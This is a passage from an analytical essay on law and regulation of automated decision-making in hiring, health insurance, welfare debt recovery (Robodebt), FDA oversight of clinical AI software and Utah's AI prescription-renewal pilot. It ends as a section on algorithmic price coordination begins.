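Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two plausible conditions, there is an algorithm that produces this outcome for any level of human accuracy. A much better algorithm would not, since a perfect one would always find the two best candidates.

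The loss in this example is only half a per cent, and later work suggests that losses of this kind are usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that letting rational firms choose whether to share a technology can reduce overall welfare only modestly. Firms do better still if they pool their separate estimates and all use the average, which contains more information than one algorithm's estimate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), welfare can improve drastically if firms use a shared score strategically instead of all interviewing the top scorers. These results are reassuring about overall welfare, but not about the 100 applicants whom every employer rejected.

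### How much do different models agree?

Employers rarely all use the same model, so it matters how often different models make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to measure this. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10 per cent of people, both would fail the same 1 per cent if their failures were independent. If they fail the same 4 per cent instead, the measure is 4. In the paper's tests, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often than chance would predict, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups. Comparing groups, as discrimination law does, would therefore miss much of the problem.

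Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from several vendors may therefore protect applicants less as the models improve.

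Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent received none. Comparing the models with chance exaggerates the effect of AI, because some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, and human recruiters also tend to favour the same people.

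*Monocultural Biases* partly separates good reasons for models to agree from bad ones. It compares ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred a rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mainly because the models agreed more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want. But it also made most of the models treat older people less favourably. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

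The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment differed widely in how much they discriminated, so an applicant who met prejudice at one company could try another. If most available models share the same bias, she cannot escape it by applying elsewhere. *Monocultural Biases* concludes that auditing models one at a time is not enough, and calls for regulators to measure how much different firms' biases overlap.

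Even a regulator with those measurements would have trouble holding anyone responsible. An employer doesn't break the law just because its rivals bought similar software. A claim against the vendor addresses the cause more directly, but it still requires a disparity between protected groups. A right to a second assessment by a different method would help more of the people affected, and it could also apply when a person made the first assessment.

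### Denials that few patients appeal

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna considered appropriate for it. Doctors then denied the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One patient received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. According to a company document, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

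The speed and volume figures come from company records that ProPublica obtained, not from a court's findings. Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors, applies only after patients have been treated and does not use AI. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who is now a prominent critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over the system in September.

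Patients and the estate of Gene Lokken have sued UnitedHealth, saying that it let a program called nH Predict overrule doctors. The program belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation and nursing after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

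The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals against such denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent is not the program's error rate, although many people online quote it as one. The low appeal rate matters more. If the allegation is right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if only a tenth of the other denials were wrong, nearly 10,000 patients would go without care they were entitled to. An insurer that loses an appeal ordinarily pays only what it owed all along, so appeals give it almost no financial reason to be careful.

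Official figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are less extreme but follow the same pattern. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, which leaves about 2.8 million denials that nobody challenged. The figures include denials by people as well as by software, so AI did not create the problem, although it makes it very easy to issue more denials.

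UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. It says the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that the company employs about 122 physicians to review every case that might end in a denial. But Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's prediction, and says staff who missed it risked discipline.

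A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase does not prove that nH Predict caused the denials, because UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. The court has left open whether nH Predict decides coverage at all.

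### Turning small claims into a large one

Patients must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from this requirement because they alleged that appeals were futile and the harm irreparable (DLA Piper, 2025). He also held that federal law displaced most of their state-law claims, but he allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract (The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

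The contract claims depend on a promise in the insurer's documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. This makes them well suited to a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, because a court may need only one inquiry to find out whether a program had replaced the physicians. It would need thousands to find out whether each denial was medically right.

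The plaintiffs also have a way of calculating damages for everyone at once. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the clinician review their premiums were meant to buy. UnitedHealth responds with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The court let UnitedHealth add that defence on 1 September (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

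No court has yet ruled that UnitedHealth did anything wrong, or that the case can proceed as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class certification and set December 2027 as the target for having the case ready for trial, but in September the court told the parties to propose new dates. Lokken will have been dead for years before any trial, and many other members of the proposed class are old and ill.

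### Rules that require an individual decision

Medicare now has a decision rule that closely fits the allegations. Its federal administrators issued regulations in April 2023, effective for 2024, that require private plans to judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the administrators explained in guidance that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

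The rule is well aimed, because treating each patient as the average of a group is the easiest mistake to make when one system handles millions of cases. Its weakness is enforcement. The administrators can audit and penalise plans, but a patient's own remedy is usually an appeal, which few people file.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is mostly a tool rule. It forbids health insurers' software to deny care on grounds of medical necessity or to rely solely on group data, and it lets regulators inspect the software. California law already reserved such denials for physicians and other qualified professionals, so the statute mainly removes doubt about whether a program can make them. It sets no minimum time for a physician's review. Requiring a physician to decide would not by itself have stopped the PxDx denials, since doctors signed all of them. The duty to consider the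 patient's own records is more useful, because a log of 1.2 seconds per claim is good evidence that nobody read the records. SB 1120 does little for patients like Lokken, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far an unlawful rule can spread before a court considers it. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It divided each person's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system could raise a debt, and the person had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

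Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation spread his A$26,000 evenly over the year, so he appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. This mistake didn't require machine learning, but automating checks that officials had previously done by hand raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

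The law was clear enough. Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal, though an appeal could have led to a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn that someone had won. In 2019 one woman went to the Federal Court, and the government cancelled her debt, which left the judge with little to decide. That November, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded in another woman's case.

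When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that the cabinet had approved the scheme without knowing about advice that the scheme needed new legislation.

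Some of the commission's recommendations were tool rules, such as opening the government's algorithms to independent experts. Its recommendation that the tribunal publish significant rulings would help whether a person or a machine had made the decision. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat Robodebt as an example of automated harm without adequate legal control. For AI agents, they propose software that checks each act against the applicable law as it happens. Such a check would have stopped Robodebt only if someone independent had written it, because the government would have programmed in its own mistaken view of the law.

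### When scale helps the victims

Because the system repeated the same error, the error was also easier to repair. Once the government gave in, it could search its records for every debt based on averaging, and in May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. If thousands of officials had each misjudged a few cases differently, nobody could have found all the mistakes. A class action added A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Few of the victims could have afforded to sue alone over a debt of a few thousand dollars.

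Decisions made by a single system are also easier to challenge in an American class action. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for sex discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If one program had made them, the women could have argued much more convincingly that their claims shared a common question. A company can weaken this argument by letting each customer configure the software, as Workday says its customers do. It can also avoid class actions by having customers or employees agree to individual arbitration, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly allowed. A $350 claim is then hardly worth bringing alone, even if 100,000 other people have the same one.

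Scale therefore helps enforcement when one identifiable organisation applies the same rule to everyone and keeps the records, and someone can act for everyone affected. It defeats enforcement when each victim must discover and contest the error alone, or when the harm comes from many organisations whose separate choices are all lawful. Even successful collective action comes too late for a patient who needed care in the month it was denied.

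Legislatures can shorten the delay without writing a rule about AI. If a tribunal finds an organisation's standard method unlawful, the law could require the organisation either to appeal promptly or to stop using the method on everyone, whether clerks or software apply it. Such a rule would have required the Australian government to appeal Carney's decision or stop using the method, but it went on raising debts for more than two years without appealing.

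## Medicine, where both the clinician and the device are regulated

Doctors signed all of Cigna's batch denials, but that did little to protect patients whose files nobody opened. American law still relies on the doctor as the main safeguard for a large class of medical software. Software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can check the basis for its advice and decide for themselves.

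### The doctor and the product

When a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, state law governs her decision. A state board licenses doctors and can suspend them, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice, the medical form of negligence. The patient must prove that the doctor did worse than a reasonably competent doctor would have done. The test is the same whether the mistake began with a textbook, a colleague or a computer, so malpractice law is a decision rule.

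The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the tool. Federal law defines a medical device broadly enough to include software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and makers of riskier devices need the FDA's permission before selling them. For most AI products, the maker gets permission by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a device already on the market. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

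Congress wrote this division into the device statute, which bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's choice to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A radiologist may therefore use a lung-scan program on a kind of patient its maker never tested it on. If the patient is harmed, she answers to a court or her licensing board.

Whether a patient can sue a device's manufacturer under state law can depend on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval generally protects a manufacturer from state-law claims that its device was unsafe. Most AI devices take an easier route that usually gives no such protection, so their makers have a reason to do more than the FDA requires.

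Malpractice law can also push doctors to follow the software. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI program had spotted the bleed, compared with 56 per cent if the radiologist had worked without AI. A doctor who expects jurors to decide this way has a reason to act on AI warnings even when she doubts them.

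### Four conditions for an exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers only software that meets all four of its conditions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets those conditions.

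First, the program must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heartbeat trace. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Second, the program must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines. Third, it must support a health professional or give her recommendations. A program fails this condition if it advises patients or issues a specific diagnosis or instruction.

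The fourth and most important condition is that the developer must intend the professional to be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends telling her in plain language what information the program uses, how it works, which data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The program should also alert her to anything missing from the patient's record.

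One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because the developer does not adequately disclose which details the program takes from the patient's record or which of them most influenced the recommendation. The exemption is therefore hard to obtain for a neural network whose developer cannot determine which details mattered most.

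Two products illustrate the conditions. One lists treatments based on clinical guidelines for a patient with kidney failure. The other sounds an alarm when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours.

| Condition | Treatment list | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses only separate test results and occasional measurements |
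| Works with medical information | Met | Met on the same basis |
| Supports a professional or gives her recommendations | Met, because it offers options | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnosis |
| Lets her review the basis independently | Met if it identifies the guidelines and shows how the patient fits them | Not met, because she has too little time |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

The exemption is part of a rule about tools, but whether it applies depends largely on how a person will make the decision. Under the exemption, the FDA does not check the treatment list. If the software matches patients to the wrong guideline, the law relies on the kidney specialist to notice.

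### Urgent decisions

The FDA has changed its reasons for regulating software that gives urgent advice. In its 2022 guidance, it read the third condition as covering only software "not intended to support time-critical decision-making", as *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains. Critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved urgency to the fourth condition, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. It reissued the new guidance on 29 January to delete references to urgency left under the third condition.

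Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The FDA's new reasoning is better because it depends on whether a person has time to intervene, which should also be the test for trading. The FDA bases this reasoning on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they are in a hurry.

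The revision made a larger change to how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the agency expected such software to give a list of options, even where only one made medical sense. It still says a program with one specific output fails the third condition, but it will not enforce the law against that program if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. It gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

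Covington notes that the FDA defines neither "clinically appropriate" nor "time-critical". The first gap matters more, because doctors often want the software to work out whether only one treatment is appropriate.

Under the same policy, the FDA will leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from smoking history, blood pressure and similar information, but will regulate the program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that nobody can tell where the line falls between these two examples. They also warn that risk scores can endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. A doctor has more time to think about a ten-year prediction, but may not learn for ten years that it was wrong.

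### Do clinicians catch the machine's errors?

The exemption assumes that clinicians will notice a bad recommendation if they can see its basis. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

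For some patients the clinicians also saw an AI model's prediction. Some came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, and the difference between those two losses could easily have been due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have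 revealed the bias.

If these effects held in a hospital, average accuracy would still improve as long as the software was biased in fewer than about a third of cases. But the harm would fall mainly on the patients affected by the bias, in this example old people.

Jabbour and colleagues' image models now look dated, but doctors make similar mistakes with newer AI. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Although they were free to ignore the advice, they scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice.

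Other studies confirm that good advice helps and that explanations may add little. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers after reading GPT-4's recommendations. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among doctors who saw a white man and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding explanations brought it to 88.5 per cent, not a significant further gain.

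Clinicians may also lose the skill they need to check the software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

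These findings suggest that the fourth condition is the wrong criterion, because a developer can meet it by supplying information, and the FDA expects tests with users only "in some cases". The agency could instead ask developers to plant errors in a realistic trial and report how many the clinicians catch. If clinicians usually miss a product's errors, it should not be exempt just because they could, in theory, have read the explanation.

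### Human oversight as an excuse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found that most demanded oversight that people cannot reliably provide. He argues that these policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify using a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works.

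The medical exemption carries the same danger. A vendor can sell a program without FDA review because a doctor will check its advice, while the doctor may assume that someone tested the program before her hospital bought it.

Review does help in some settings. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff saw a computer-generated risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were more likely to overrule the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had said.

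In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and the radiologists made the final decision. Results from 2026 show that this method detected 81 per cent of cancers, compared with 74 per cent when two radiologists read every scan without AI. It also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The radiologists could examine the whole image themselves, so they were far better placed to disagree with the AI than if they had read only a machine's summary.

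In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI. Human review is therefore least likely to improve accuracy where the software is already better than its reviewers, which is also where hospitals will most want to use the software.

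### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that continually calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it and there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

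The researchers first measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random scores would do so 50 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent.

At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it correctly flagged.

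A later study at the same hospital suggests that the model partly repeated what doctors already suspected. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that it ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53 per cent when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood.

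Clinicians could override every alert, but that would not have shown them how poor the model was. A nurse notices false alarms on her own ward, but she cannot count the cases the model missed across the hospital, and nobody at one hospital sees the results at the others. Someone has to test the product on thousands of patients, which is a strong argument for regulating the tool here. Epic disputed the 2021 findings, but in 2022 it released a new version that hospitals are meant to train on their own data before use.

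A better sepsis alarm may save lives. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by a different system before they were treated. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians who confirmed alerts sooner may also have been better or less busy, so the system probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

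Under the FDA's current interpretation, a sepsis alarm needs the agency's permission. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, in April 2024.

### Software that changes after approval

Device law is also hard to apply to AI, because it was developed for products that stay the same. The maker of an authorised device ordinarily needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is seldom a burden for the maker of a scalpel, but a developer that could improve its model every month would have to either keep applying for new authorisations or leave a worse version in use.

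In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes covered by a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a program that finds eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. The plan for updating the program might let the maker add a second type of camera if the retrained program detects at least 87 per cent of diseased eyes in 1,000 new photographs and wrongly flags at most 10 per cent of healthy ones. If the update misses either target, the maker must keep the old version or submit a new application.

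Such a plan works well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test separately. It does not help when the software stays the same and the patients change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43 per cent across 24 hospitals, even though they had 35 per cent fewer patients. Nobody had updated the model, so a rule about updates would not have applied.

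Generative AI makes both problems harder. Devices that use it may change continuously, or their performance may drift without any distinct update (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's language model may not know when that developer changes the model.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices. It suggests testing them periodically after release, with clinicians reviewing samples of their output. It also raises the possibility of letting developers of underlying models file information with the FDA for device makers to rely on. This would divide responsibility sensibly, since device makers often cannot get this information themselves. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

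### Diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI program that can diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many patients never get the yearly eye examination that could prevent this. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning in 12 months.

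The manufacturer tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. At those rates, if 240 out of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, about the same proportion as in the trial, the program would find 209 of them, miss 31 and send 71 other patients to a specialist unnecessarily.

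Those 31 people have to be weighed against the many patients who would otherwise have no examination at all. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the automated test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist.

Retinal screening suits a machine that works alone. The task is narrow, researchers can compare each answer with an expert reading, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch a mistake. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This avoids an argument over whether the clinic's doctor should have corrected a result she was not expected to check.

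### Utah's prescription renewals

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. These old rules bar AI from renewing prescriptions however well it performs, even though renewal looks simpler than diagnosing eye disease. Utah has a programme for suspending state rules that impede new AI products, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with the company Doctronic. The state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company kept to a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

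Patients can ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew a human professional's prescription for any of about 190 common drugs. The system checks the patient's identity and medical history, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It cannot renew prescriptions for controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

The contract has three phases. Healthesystems reports that doctors must review renewals for the first 250 patients before these go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and after that, reviews are only monthly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10 per cent of cases. In August the pilot was still in the first phase.

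Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases that doctor wanted more information, so a second doctor also reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

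These results are encouraging but weak evidence. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either of them approved it. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it had failed to ask. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, but the figures so far would not cover the adjusted version.

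The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. It also acknowledges that outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately misused the system, and that the office lacked robust evidence of benefits. The first phase is too small to detect rare harm. If none of 250 patients is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Doctors also approve every renewal in this phase, so a clean record would partly reflect their checks.

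The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it took effect. In an April letter to the state, its members called for the pilot to stop (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that their suggestions had led to many safeguards. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

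The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients to be a device, but it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the contract regulates much of what licensing law and device law would otherwise regulate.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports further projects in October, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Their use of outside evaluators is a clear improvement on asking a company's own doctors to assess its product. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

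### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it.

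In its August discussion paper, the FDA borrows from licensing too. It considers assessing generative AI devices by competence, first with standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from clinical use. The requirements would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly an error could hurt someone. But in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do all this. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

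Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a chatbot than for a doctor. In an Oxford study published in 2026, language models that were already old identified the relevant condition in 95 per cent of written cases. But when 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in the same cases, those using the models identified it less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people without them. The users left out important details or misunderstood the replies. Newer models may ask better questions, but a licensing test would have to include real patients to show whether they do.

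The FDA also has to choose which clinicians to compare an AI device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering either a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". The median is a reasonable standard where the alternative is an ordinary doctor, and arguably too strict where patients would otherwise see nobody. Average accuracy is not enough in either case, because a system that overlooks a drug interaction will overlook it in every patient.

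A doctor's licence also works as a threat, because losing it would end her career. A model has no career, so a state would have to direct the threat at the company that runs it and require that company to carry enough insurance. Suspending a model would also be harder than suspending a doctor, whose patients can usually see a colleague. If one system renewed prescriptions for a million people, suspending it could leave many of them without medicine within weeks, so a regulator might hesitate even after finding a serious fault. A state that licenses such a system should require the company to arrange in advance for someone else to take over the renewals if the system is suspended.

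## Conduct that the rule's authors did not foresee

Utah had to suspend its prescribing laws for Doctronic because their authors had assumed that only people would prescribe. Assumptions about how people behave can also leave a harm outside the law. Action rules are particularly prone to this because they describe a wrong by the way people usually commit it.

Price-fixing is the clearest example. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who wanted to charge more than competition allowed usually had to talk to each other first, so Congress banned the agreement rather than the high price. A seller that only watches its rivals and matches their prices does not break this law, even if customers pay just as much. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without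 communication is generally lawful, even when autonomous programs do it and prices end up high.

Congress could not easily have banned the high price instead. Prices also rise after a bad harvest or when a product is popular, and a court seldom knows what the competitive price would have been. The antitrust scholar Donald Turner added in 1962 that a judge would not know what to order. For example, two petrol stations on the same street could hardly obey an order to ignore each other's prices.

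### How a price can hold without an agreement

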